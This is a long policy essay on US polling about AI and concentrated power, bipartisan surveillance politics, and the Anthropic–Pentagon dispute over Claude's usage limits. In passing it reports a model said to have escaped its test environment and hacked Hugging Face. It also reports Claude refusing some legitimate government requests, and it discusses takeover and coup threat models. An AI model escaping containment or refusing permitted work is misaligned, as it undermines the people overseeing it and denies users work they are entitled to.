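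The toplines give only totals for the monopoly question, but the institute does split a broader question by 2024 vote. That question asked people to choose between a "pro-human" vision of AI and a vision of fast progress with few rules. Among Kamala Harris voters, 89% chose the pro-human vision, as did 73% of Trump voters. But that vision also covered children, privacy, human control and legal responsibility, so a Trump voter could have chosen it without caring about concentrated power.

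Trump voters made up a little under half of the sample, so at least about a third of them must have chosen the anti-monopoly statement, even if everyone else chose it too. If the gap between the parties was the same 16 points as on the overall vision, about 61% of Trump voters and 77% of Harris voters would have chosen it. That is a guess, though a plausible one, since the institute reports that neither group gave a majority to the industry's side on any issue.

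The AI Policy Institute, which also campaigns for AI regulation, reached a similar conclusion in June. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), its paper on the polling, calls partisan differences negligible. The pollsters paired most policy options with the strongest objection to each, which is a harder test of support than asking people whether they favor safety.

### Executives or officials

The Future of Life Institute's anti-monopoly statement says that "executives or officials" should not settle the big decisions alone. The principle is sensible, but someone who fears Sam Altman and someone who fears the federal government would both agree with it, so agreement doesn't show whether voters worry more about companies or government. For the Fox News poll *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, a Democratic and a Republican firm jointly asked 1,002 registered voters in June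 2026 whether Big Tech or big government was the greater threat to the country's future. Big Tech led by 52% to 47%, with a margin of error of three points. Because Fox has firms from both parties run its polls together, they are a useful check on those of advocacy groups.

Republicans and independents divided about evenly, so Democrats must account for most of the lead. Very conservative voters chose big government by 11 points. A speech about technology billionaires would therefore start with support from about half of Republicans, but not the more conservative half.

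In 2019, 58% had named government and 35% technology companies. Trump was president in both years, so a change of president can't explain the shift. One of the pollsters, Chris Anderson, thinks voters are reconsidering who holds power as AI enters daily life. That may be right, but the question was about Big Tech in general, and people have other complaints about those companies. Napolitan News Service's *Strong Majority Says AI Gives More Power To Tech Companies Than Users* (2025) is more directly about AI, and reports that 59% of voters agreed with the headline. But voters can believe that AI favours companies over their customers without expecting anyone to take over the country.

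Two other sets of figures show how much wording and the choice of remedy affect responses. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports surveys from December 2025 and March 2026, each with more than 6,000 respondents. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), compiled by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, includes a November 2025 poll on preemption by YouGov and the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that opposes preemption. Both sources group respondents by their 2024 vote.

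| Position | Trump voters | Harris voters | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the overall "pro-human" vision (Future of Life Institute) | 73% | 89% | 16 |
| Thinks America is rigged for the elite (Blue Rose Research) | 41% | 88% | 47 |
| Would limit technology companies' AI profits and make them pay for lost jobs (Blue Rose Research) | 46% | 64% | 18 |
| Puts help for displaced workers ahead of technology profits (Blue Rose Research) | 50% | 67% | 17 |
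| Opposes using a defence bill to block state AI laws (Public Citizen) | 43% | 70% | 27 |

The parties are much further apart on whether a rich elite has rigged the country than on whether AI companies should keep all their profits. Only 30% of Trump voters said that companies should be free to profit from AI as much as the market allows. A campaigner who uses the standard language of left-wing populism may therefore lose Trump voters who would have accepted limits on AI companies. The comparison is loose because the questions differ in more than their subject, but a 47-point gap is hard to explain by wording alone.

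Trump voters opposed the preemption measure by 43% to 25%, with about a third undecided. When the AI Policy Institute later asked a question with more options, half of voters wanted states to be free to pass AI laws until there is a federal one, 20% wanted states to keep that freedom permanently, and 16% wanted to forbid state AI laws. Only 20% of Republicans wanted to forbid them. Many voters apparently object to removing state laws with nothing to replace them, but would accept a federal standard later.

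General views of AI have begun to divide along party lines. Fox News (2026) reported that in April 2026, 53% of Republicans had a favourable view of AI, while 61% of Democrats and 64% of independents had an unfavourable one. Among Republicans who identified with Trump's MAGA movement, 57% had a favourable view. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue, since voters said the Democrats would handle AI better by 51% to 46%, a difference within the margin of error.

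People who like AI can still want rules for it. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports a survey in which 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats said the government had done too little about AI. The article suggests that Republicans may have different worries, such as Chinese AI. If so, majorities in both parties want the government to do more but disagree about whom it should act against.

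### How much voters care

Senators can ignore a view that most voters hold if hardly any vote on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that when an issue ranks low with the public, officials and lobbyists decide the outcome. They draw on a June 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, where two of them work. The survey covered about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents rated AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

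When asked about AI directly, 57% of the same people were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. They thought, by 42% to 33%, that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people with little power see AI as one more part of a system that already fails them. That reading favours the power framing, but it is based on the pattern of answers across groups. The survey did not test how people respond when a campaigner makes that argument.

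Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance to Americans in early 2026, but found that it had risen more over the previous year than any other issue. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that AI ranked above guns, climate change and abortion. Parties have fought whole campaigns over abortion, so an issue with a middling rank can still matter a great deal to some voters.

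These rankings are for AI as a whole. Open questions better show whether people are thinking about concentrated power, because respondents supply their own answers. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) recorded spoken answers from 1,087 American adults in March and April. Their most common worries were a lack of regulation, job losses and the erosion of truth through misinformation and deepfakes. In Fox's June poll, 10% called AI frightening or dangerous, 5% mentioned jobs and 3% mentioned possible abuse. Concentrated power was not among the published categories, though some people who worry about abuse or regulation may have had it in mind. Most voters agree that AI gives too few people too much power when a pollster suggests it, but few raise it themselves.

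### What happens when people hear a message

Several groups have also compared messages. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, came closest to including one about power. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies and showed them five quotations in random order, without the speakers' names. Forty-four per cent agreed with a quotation from Senator Josh Hawley, who said that AI works against the working man and "is operating to install a rich and powerful elite". Thirty-two per cent agreed with one from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who called developing AI a moral obligation. The highest share, 60%, agreed with Pope Leo XIV's statement that builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment.

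Hawley's relative success is encouraging for the power framing, especially since respondents didn't know that a Republican had made the statement. But it also mentions work, liberty and American ideals, and any of these may have won people over. None of the five quotations warned of extinction, so the comparison can't show whether warnings about power win more agreement than warnings about catastrophe. Toscano and Stone don't break these answers down by party, and respondents may have agreed with a statement without changing their minds because of it.

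Trippenbach and colleagues ran a more systematic comparison in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each of 1,063 Americans completed 15 rounds, picking the most and least compelling of four messages in each. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents respondents from calling every message important. A message scores zero if people pick it as most compelling and least compelling equally often.

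Jobs came first and children second, and all three messages about children did about equally well. Weapons of mass destruction had a modest score. People picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling more often than as most compelling, and existential risk came last. One odd message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the average for mental health. Without it, that theme would have scored about zero.

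Inequality was the theme nearest to concentrated power, and its poor result should worry people who expect the power framing to be popular. But a society can be very unequal while courts and elections still restrain the rich, so a warning that a few executives might escape the law could do better or worse than one about the distribution of wealth. The main finding by party was that the theme of weapons of mass destruction appealed chiefly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Inequality did best with people aged 25 to 34.

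The result for existential risk fits Leicht's expectation that movements drift towards neighbouring causes, because organisers who follow this evidence will talk about jobs and children. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend doing so, in the hope that public pressure will then produce broader safeguards. Their test doesn't show that it would. They tested which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative, but did not count any petitions or calls. In focus groups, people who cared a lot about jobs rarely connected their own prospects with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

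Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a speech meant to connect everyday worries with catastrophic risk. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which passages please or annoy them. Engagious held separate sessions for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in July and August 2026. The speech started with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to future dangers and ended with six proposed policies, including government tests of AI systems and a compulsory off-switch.

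One line in the speech about future dangers concerned people using AI to gain control over others. It came between a line about people causing a catastrophe with AI and one about AI itself becoming a threat. Engagious gives no separate score for this line, so the tests show only that conservatives and liberals could both accept a speech that included it. The summary also doesn't give the number of participants, and focus groups are usually small.

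In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August it described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious reports that this made catastrophic risk plausible to people who had dismissed it as scaremongering. The researchers also changed other parts of the script, including an admission that the subject sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not fully explain the shift.

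Even after hearing the script, conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly. They preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucrats, and they worried more than liberals about China getting advanced chips. Some liberals thought companies would flout the rules or the government would enforce them badly, and one woman asked who would regulate the regulators. Participants in the July sessions supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

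*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest and oldest randomised experiment on AI messages. The researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results later. About 3,300 people were in a control group, and the rest read a statement by an invented politician who was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about the economic effects of AI and automation. The pessimist predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.

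In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement, a politician's warning about jobs, raised this by 6.7 points, while the optimistic one, about productivity, lowered it by 2.6. None of the statements was about concentrated power, but the study also measured support for constraining big technology companies by regulating them more strictly or breaking them up. All three statements raised that support slightly and by similar amounts, though the evidence for an effect was borderline.

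People's willingness to sign a petition fell by about three points after the optimistic statement and three and a half after the balanced one, but did not change significantly after the pessimistic one. The paper's subtitle, which says that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, is therefore true of the first two statements but not of the pessimistic kind that campaigners would use. Although 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, only around 3% signed a real one. When the researchers questioned 2,991 participants again about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

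Battiston and colleagues found no significant differences by political ideology, but this is limited evidence of bipartisan appeal. Even if the participants had been split equally between left and right, the study could have reliably detected only differences of about seven points or more, which is larger than the average effect of the pessimistic statement. The warning could have worked much better on the left than on the right without the study detecting it.

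People may also agree about rules for AI without being persuaded by a message. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, participants chose between pairs of invented proposals that varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Comparing many such choices lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters.

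Safety had the largest effect on people's choices, and a proposal that put it first was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one that favoured innovation. People also preferred regulation by governments to self-regulation by firms, but this preference was about a quarter as large. It held in the United States but not in Brazil, where people slightly preferred self-regulation. Left–right ideology made no difference to any of the three preferences measured.

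The choice between governments and firms is the part relevant to concentrated power, but it concerns who should write the rules. Someone who prefers a government regulator may still fear a government that uses AI to rule without consent, and none of the proposals limited the power of whoever was in charge. The finding on ideology also pools seven countries, where "left" and "right" mean different things, so it doesn't rule out a difference between American Republicans and Democrats.

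Party matters more once a message comes from a candidate. Toscano and Stone randomly assigned each respondent one Democratic or Republican candidate with one position on AI. Trump and Harris voters both favoured candidates who would make companies liable for harm to children. In the states that Trump had won most heavily, both groups turned against Republican candidates who supported preemption, but this did not happen in other states. Toscano and Stone advise caution about how people say they would vote. They did not test a candidate who promised to stop anyone from gaining too much power through AI.

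Blue Rose Research measured how much more than a thousand social-media-style videos raised support for Democrats. Those that combined AI with economic populism did better than videos on other topics. In its sample script, the speaker says mega-corporations plan to fire everyone and keep the profits, promises guaranteed jobs, health care and housing at the expense of corporations and billionaires, and ends with "They work for the bots. We work for you." The aim of raising support for one party should worry anyone hoping for a bipartisan movement.

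The promises may have caused most of the effect, so this result doesn't isolate the power framing either. But if Democratic strategists believe it, they have a good reason to make hostility to AI billionaires part of their party's campaigns. Republican politicians would then have a reason to defend the companies, or at least to avoid repeating the Democrats' lines. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* warns that AI risk could become partisan in this way, except that here the message would spread because it wins votes for one side.

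### An experiment that would isolate the power framing

None of these experiments compares a warning about concentrated power with a warning about extinction while keeping everything else the same. A good test would randomly assign Republicans and Democrats to read one of three short warnings or, as a baseline, a short text about something unrelated. The warnings would describe a small group using AI to gain unchecked power, an AI system escaping human control, and mass job losses. They should be equally long and vivid, and include the same proposal for a law, such as one requiring independent tests of advanced models for hidden loyalties and dangerous abilities.

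The power text should have at least two versions, one about the heads of AI companies and one about federal officials. Judging by the Fox poll, the first would probably do better with Democrats and the second with very conservative voters. A version that named both might appeal to both groups, or each might see it as an attack on people they trust. The researchers could also vary whether the message is attributed to a Republican, a Democrat or no one, since voters will usually hear it from someone whose party they know.

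Participants would then say whether they supported the law and where AI ranked among their concerns, and could send a real message to their senators. Battiston and colleagues' figures on petitions show why the last step matters. Participants should also be asked how much they want protection against AI escaping human control. If the power text raised support for the law but lowered support for this protection, it would be drawing concern away from catastrophic AI risk, as Leicht fears. The researchers should repeat the questions two months later, because short-lived effects would be of little use in a campaign lasting years.

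Such a study would have to be large. If about half of the participants support the law and *n* people from each party read each text, the standard error of the difference between a text's effect on Republicans and its effect on Democrats is about 1/√*n*. To have an 80% chance of being detected, a difference must be about 2.8 times the standard error. For a difference of five points, *n* must therefore be (2.8/0.05)², or about 3,100. With four texts and two parties, the study would require about 25,000 people, and more if it included extra versions of the power text.

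Detecting a difference of ten points would take only about 6,300 people for the four basic texts. That is feasible, since the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) included 8,255 people in research on metaphors, values and other ways of presenting AI's effects on society. But most messages move opinion by only a few points, so a study of that size that found no significant difference between the parties would leave the question open. Campaigners might still take that result as proof that the message works on both sides.

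## Government surveillance: left–right alliances before and after AI

Left and right in the United States were voting together against government surveillance long before anyone worried about AI companies. Both have usually feared the federal executive, and several times they have agreed on the exact wording of a law. Surveillance is therefore about as favourable a case as supporters of the power framing could find, which makes it a good test of how much such an alliance can win.

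### From the Clipper chip to the phone records

In April 1993, the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had designed it. The chip would scramble calls so that ordinary eavesdroppers heard only noise. But two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority for a wiretap could collect both halves and listen in.

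Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation campaigned against the chip, and so did William Safire, a conservative columnist at the *New York Times*. Technology companies also opposed it because they doubted that foreigners would buy phones whose encryption keys the US government held. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, showed that users could block the government's access and still use the encryption. The administration had made the chip a voluntary standard, but hardly anyone bought it, and officials had given up on it by about 1996.

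Congress never voted on the Clipper chip, but in October 1994 it passed a law that made telephone companies build networks the police could tap. Republican Bob Goodlatte and Democrat Zoe Lofgren later led a bill to relax export controls on strong encryption, and more than half the House co-sponsored it. The bill never became law, though the Clinton administration loosened the controls itself in 2000. Some politicians seem to object less to surveillance once they are in charge of it. John Ashcroft, who had attacked Clinton's encryption plans as a Republican senator, became attorney general in 2001 and a leading defender of the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance.

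In June 2013, the NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The records covered numbers, times and durations, but not what people said. A month later two Michigan congressmen, the libertarian Republican Justin Amash and the liberal Democrat John Conyers, proposed to end funding for collecting the records of people who were not under investigation. President Obama, the Republican speaker and the House Democratic leader all opposed their amendment, and the House rejected it by 217 votes to 205. The 94 Republicans and 111 Democrats who voted for it came from the wings of their parties and, unlike the two sides in many such votes, shared a reason for their position.

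Two years later, the alliance got a law ending the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. In May 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 of the Patriot Act did not authorise the programme, and the section was due to expire at the end of that month. The House passed the USA Freedom Act by 338 to 88. In the Senate, opponents including the Republican Rand Paul held up an unamended extension until Section 215 expired, and senators then passed the House bill by 67 to 32. Under the act, phone companies kept the records, and the government needed court approval to request those connected with a particular search term. Conyers supported the bill, but Amash voted against it because he thought it too weak.

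### The fight over Section 702

The argument then moved to Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets US agencies intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026) reports that the programme has nearly 350,000 targets a year. Some of them talk to Americans, whose calls, texts and emails end up in a database that federal agents can search for an American's name without a judge's approval.

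In April 2024, the Republican Andy Biggs, working with the progressive Democrat Pramila Jayapal and others, proposed an amendment to require a warrant for most searches for Americans' communications in data collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The amendment failed in the House on a 212–212 tie, with 128 Republicans and 84 Democrats in favour. The Biden administration opposed it, as did Mike Johnson, who had favoured a warrant rule before he became speaker. Congress then renewed Section 702 for two years without the rule and widened the range of companies that must help with the surveillance.

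Donald Trump called for major reform of Section 702 during his 2024 campaign, and Kash Patel, now the director of the FBI, had also called for it. In office, both defend the programme, according to *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary in Homeland Security News Wire. Trump asked for an 18-month extension with no changes. According to Kim (2026), in *House approves short-term extension of key surveillance law*, the House rejected a five-year deal with some reforms in April 2026, and 20 Republicans then helped to block the 18-month version.

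On 29 April, the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 to 191. It required FBI lawyers to approve searches for Americans' information and introduced the threat of prison for officials who deliberately misused the system, but it didn't require a warrant. Critics on the left and right raised nearly the same objections. Newsmax's *House OKs Bill to Extend Divisive US Surveillance Program* (2026) quotes Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, on the Americans who died to protect the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. It also quotes Jamie Raskin, a Maryland progressive, who complained that agents would still read Americans' messages without a judge's review.

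To win over conservatives, Johnson had attached a ban on a government-issued digital dollar to the surveillance renewal. Some conservatives feared that such a currency would let officials watch what people buy. The Senate's Republican leader had already said that the ban could not pass there, and it helped sink the renewal. Congress passed a 45-day extension instead.

Opponents won two votes in June. On the 5th, the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the House's bill. Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?* reports that seven Republicans voted no, among them Rand Paul, Mike Lee and Josh Hawley. Six days later, a short extension that needed two-thirds of the House failed 198 to 218. DeCamp (2026), in *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers*, counted seven Democrats in favour and 19 Republicans against. One of the 19, the libertarian-leaning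 Thomas Massie, said Republicans would pass the bill if it included a warrant requirement.

Trump had just chosen Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence, and CBS News' *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy power* (2026) reported before that day's vote that the uproar over him could doom the extension. Some Democrats who would have trusted another director with the programme may have voted no because of Pulte rather than privacy.

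Section 702 expired on 12 June, but existing court orders let the surveillance continue until 17 March 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Jay Clayton, who has since become director of national intelligence, told Congress that the agencies were collecting about as much as before. In November 2026, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before their own party took control of Congress in January. Mark Warner, their leader on the Senate committee, thought the renewal would have to be part of a larger bill. If that bill were the defence budget, senators who wanted a warrant rule might have to vote against the whole budget to get one.

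Since 2013, the alliance has defeated or delayed many measures, and in 2015 it changed the law. It has done best when a surveillance power was about to expire. Congress must then act to keep the power, so a blocking coalition can win concessions that it could never pass as a separate bill. People who want to limit how governments use AI could ask for an expiry date in every law that lets them use it. This would do much less for people who want new duties for AI companies, because the companies face no new duties if Congress fails to act.

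### How many votes follow the president

These votes can also be used to check how many members change sides when the presidency changes parties. The table counts votes for the warrant rule or the funding cut, and votes against renewing surveillance without a warrant rule. The Democratic figures for 2026 are approximate.

| House vote | President | Republicans for the limit | Democrats for the limit | Result |
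|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amash–Conyers amendment, July 2013 | Obama | 94 | 111 | Limit lost, 205–217 |
| Warrant amendment, April 2024 | Biden | 128 | 84 | Limit lost on a tie, 212–212 |
| Renewal without a warrant rule, April 2024 | Biden | 88 | 59 | Renewal passed, 273–147 |
| Renewal without a warrant rule, April 2026 | Trump | 22 | about 170 | Renewal passed, 235–191 |
| Short extension, June 2026 | Trump | 19 | about 200 | Extension failed, 198–218 |

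The two April renewals are the closest comparison. Between those votes, Republican opposition fell from 88 to 22, and Democratic opposition rose from 59 to about 170. The House's membership had changed, and the 2026 bill set a longer renewal period and included the ban on a digital dollar. Even so, the shift is very large, and both parties were more willing to trust a president of their own.

Fifty-nine Democrats voted against renewing the surveillance power under Biden, and 22 Republicans voted against renewing it under Trump. Those 81 members, far short of the 218 needed for a House majority, are a rough estimate of how many would refuse this power to a president of their own party. The rest of the alliance comes from whichever party is out of the White House, so its members change after an election while its arguments stay the same. A campaign against concentrated AI power should probably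 expect its allies to change in the same way.

### What AI adds

Watching everyone has always taken a lot of people. If an agency wanted to spend one hour a year reading about each of roughly 260 million American adults, it would need about 145,000 analysts, each working about 1,800 hours a year. At $100,000 each, they would cost $14.5 billion. A person reads about 15,000 words in an hour, which is about 20,000 tokens, the small units of text that a language model processes. At a dollar per million tokens, a model could read the same material for two cents per adult, or $5.2 million in total. These prices are only illustrative, but even if the model cost a hundred times more, it would take up a small part of an American intelligence budget of around $100 billion.

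The analysts were also a safeguard, because among 145,000 people some would object to reading their neighbours' messages. It took only one person, Edward Snowden, to expose the phone records programme. Hadshar's argument about automated labour therefore also applies to the single task of reading messages.

AI can also link records and act on them. A phone that is at one address at night and another during the day probably belongs to someone who lives at the first and works at the second, so a few days of supposedly anonymous location data can identify its owner. A model could make that match for millions of phones, then add purchases, posts and travel. Acting on the results used to take the most time. If a system wrongly flagged one adult in a hundred, there would be 2.6 million false suspects, far too many for human investigators to pursue. But automated agents could open a file on each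 of them, question their benefits or delay their visas.

Much of this data is for sale. Companies called data brokers buy location and browsing records from apps and advertisers, and government agencies buy the records from them, often without the warrant they might need to demand the same information from a phone company. A warrant rule for Section 702 would not cover these purchases. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 for a bill to stop most of them, with 123 Republicans and 96 Democrats in favour, but the Senate never took it up.

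In November 2026, more than two dozen groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), asked Congress for both reforms and opposed renewing Section 702 inside a defence bill. In their letter, described in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, they added that AI is making it cheaper to compile and analyse Americans' data at scale. They addressed left and right separately, noting that conservatives have seen agencies misuse surveillance against political campaigns and that progressives distrust the current administration. The groups treat AI as a reason to hurry, but they asked for the same warrant rule as before. Neither of their two demands concerns AI that escapes human control, so on this issue the alliance has so far left out catastrophic AI risk.

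### Anthropic's two limits

The largest dispute so far over AI and state surveillance began with a contract. Its details come mostly from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The terms for military users were looser than those for the public and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human.

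The prohibitions were only written terms. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and it could not change a model or switch it off after delivering it. For some time the Pentagon had no complaint, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. On surveillance, he wrote that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He may have been thinking of purchased data. If an agency can lawfully buy the location records of millions of Americans, then using a model to analyze them all could well count as a lawful use.

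On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept his terms. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, treating it as essential to national security and forcing it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused. On the 27th, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to defence.

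A few days later, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. The next morning, the official whose memo had called the company an "unacceptable national security threat" emailed Amodei to say that the two sides were very close to a deal.

### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because there were two laws. In California, Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The statute in her case, Section 3252 of the military code, concerns an adversary who might sabotage a system or maliciously add unwanted functions. She found no evidence that Anthropic was such an adversary. Anthropic had no back door into deployed models, and the Pentagon had never documented a concern about its supply chain before Hegseth's order. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make "a public example"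 of the company for criticising it, which violated the First Amendment's protection of speech, and that it had also denied Anthropic a fair hearing. She rejected the company's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and said that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from someone else.

The Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit heard the other case. In April it refused to suspend the designation during an armed conflict, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law in this case, Section 4713 of the procurement code, is broader. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that it covers any person able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology, whether or not they are hostile. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic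 does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim because it thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing the contract terms and would have been free to do so whatever Amodei had said in public. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the majority had read the word "manipulate" more broadly than Congress intended.

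The two courts also emphasised different facts. Lin relied on evidence that the prohibitions were purely contractual. The appeals court relied on Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks. The court record describes Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Both accounts can be accurate, because a model's training can lead it to refuse legitimate work that no contract forbids.

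The appeals court's reasoning could matter well beyond Anthropic. One of 80,000 Hours' proposals for preventing a coup is to train AI systems to follow the law even when a powerful person tells them not to. An official might call a model's refusal to break the law a supply-chain risk. This could happen even if the Pentagon says it wants only lawful uses, because an official who gives an unlawful order will usually insist that it is lawful. A model trained to accept the official's word would not protect against such orders.

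Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The company complains that the ruling turns a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach "every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, and as of 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, since the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own work and its contractors' defence work, but the wider boycott remains unlawful.

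### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon has a serious argument that doesn't depend on calling Anthropic a saboteur. Voters choose the president and Congress, Congress writes the laws on war and surveillance, and courts enforce them. If a supplier may decide which lawful missions its product will support, an unelected executive like Amodei gains a share of military power without facing any of those checks. Hegseth, a cabinet secretary, used this argument about concentrated power against the AI company best known for talking about safety. He accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" and said that the president and the American people would decide, "not unelected tech executives".

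This should concern anyone who fears AI executives, because in the most direct route to a takeover that Hadshar describes, an army has come to depend on a company's systems. One Pentagon official said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders proposed that commanders call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. A commander under attack would hardly have time to wait for an answer. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military decisions, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers.

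The main weakness of the argument is that the executive branch is only one part of the elected government. Congress has never voted on whether the military may use AI to analyse bulk data about Americans. "All lawful uses" therefore includes anything lawmakers failed to forbid before the technology existed, and a cabinet secretary would decide which of those uses to pursue. If Congress wrote Anthropic's two limits into law, elected officials would have set them, and the Pentagon's objection would be much weaker.

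The effect of a company's refusal also depends on how many companies can build such a system. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who raised no such concerns. If so, one company's refusal gives it little power over the military and the public little protection. If only one company could do the work, its veto would be dangerous, and so would a government able to commandeer that company. Hayek argued for many independent owners, and Brandeis argued against financial control. Both arguments support keeping several suppliers and setting the rules in public law.

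### Who took which side

The groups that filed briefs for Anthropic came from across the political spectrum. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the libertarian Cato Institute on the same brief as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and a free-speech group. The ACLU and the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right technology think tank, also filed briefs. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, joined the foundation's brief. Catholic theologians, retired military leaders, employees of OpenAI and Google, and a teachers' union also supported Anthropic. In April, the only outside supporter of the government on the docket was a fellow of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump.

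Progressives already disliked the president, so their briefs can't show whether they acted on principle or out of partisanship, although the ACLU and the union did have to defend a very rich AI company. The libertarian and centre-right groups are better evidence of principle, because they opposed a Republican administration on a matter of national security. But think tanks don't have to win Republican primaries, and the surveillance votes suggest that elected politicians find this kind of opposition harder and that only some manage it. The judges did not divide neatly by party either. Trump had nominated both judges in the majority, but another Republican, the first President Bush, had nominated Henderson.

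Conservatives and populists who backed the Pentagon could also appeal to the principle that civilians whom voters can remove should control the military. One test of whether they hold that principle is to reverse the parties. Suppose a company run by conservatives refused to let a Democratic administration use its model to compile a list of gun owners from purchased data, and the administration then barred every defence contractor from dealing with the company. Someone who cares mainly about elected control should side with that administration too. Trump's statement makes it hard to believe that elected control was his main concern, because he attacked Anthropic as a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" as well as objecting to its contract. His response fits Mudde's account of populism well, with Anthropic cast as part of the elite.

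Anthropic's wide support may also be shallower than it looks. A free-speech lawyer could sign a brief because the government had punished criticism, and a trade association could sign because its members feared for their own contracts. Neither had to agree that the military should never use AI for mass surveillance. This incompletely theorised agreement was enough for a lawsuit, but supporters of a law would have to agree on the two limits.

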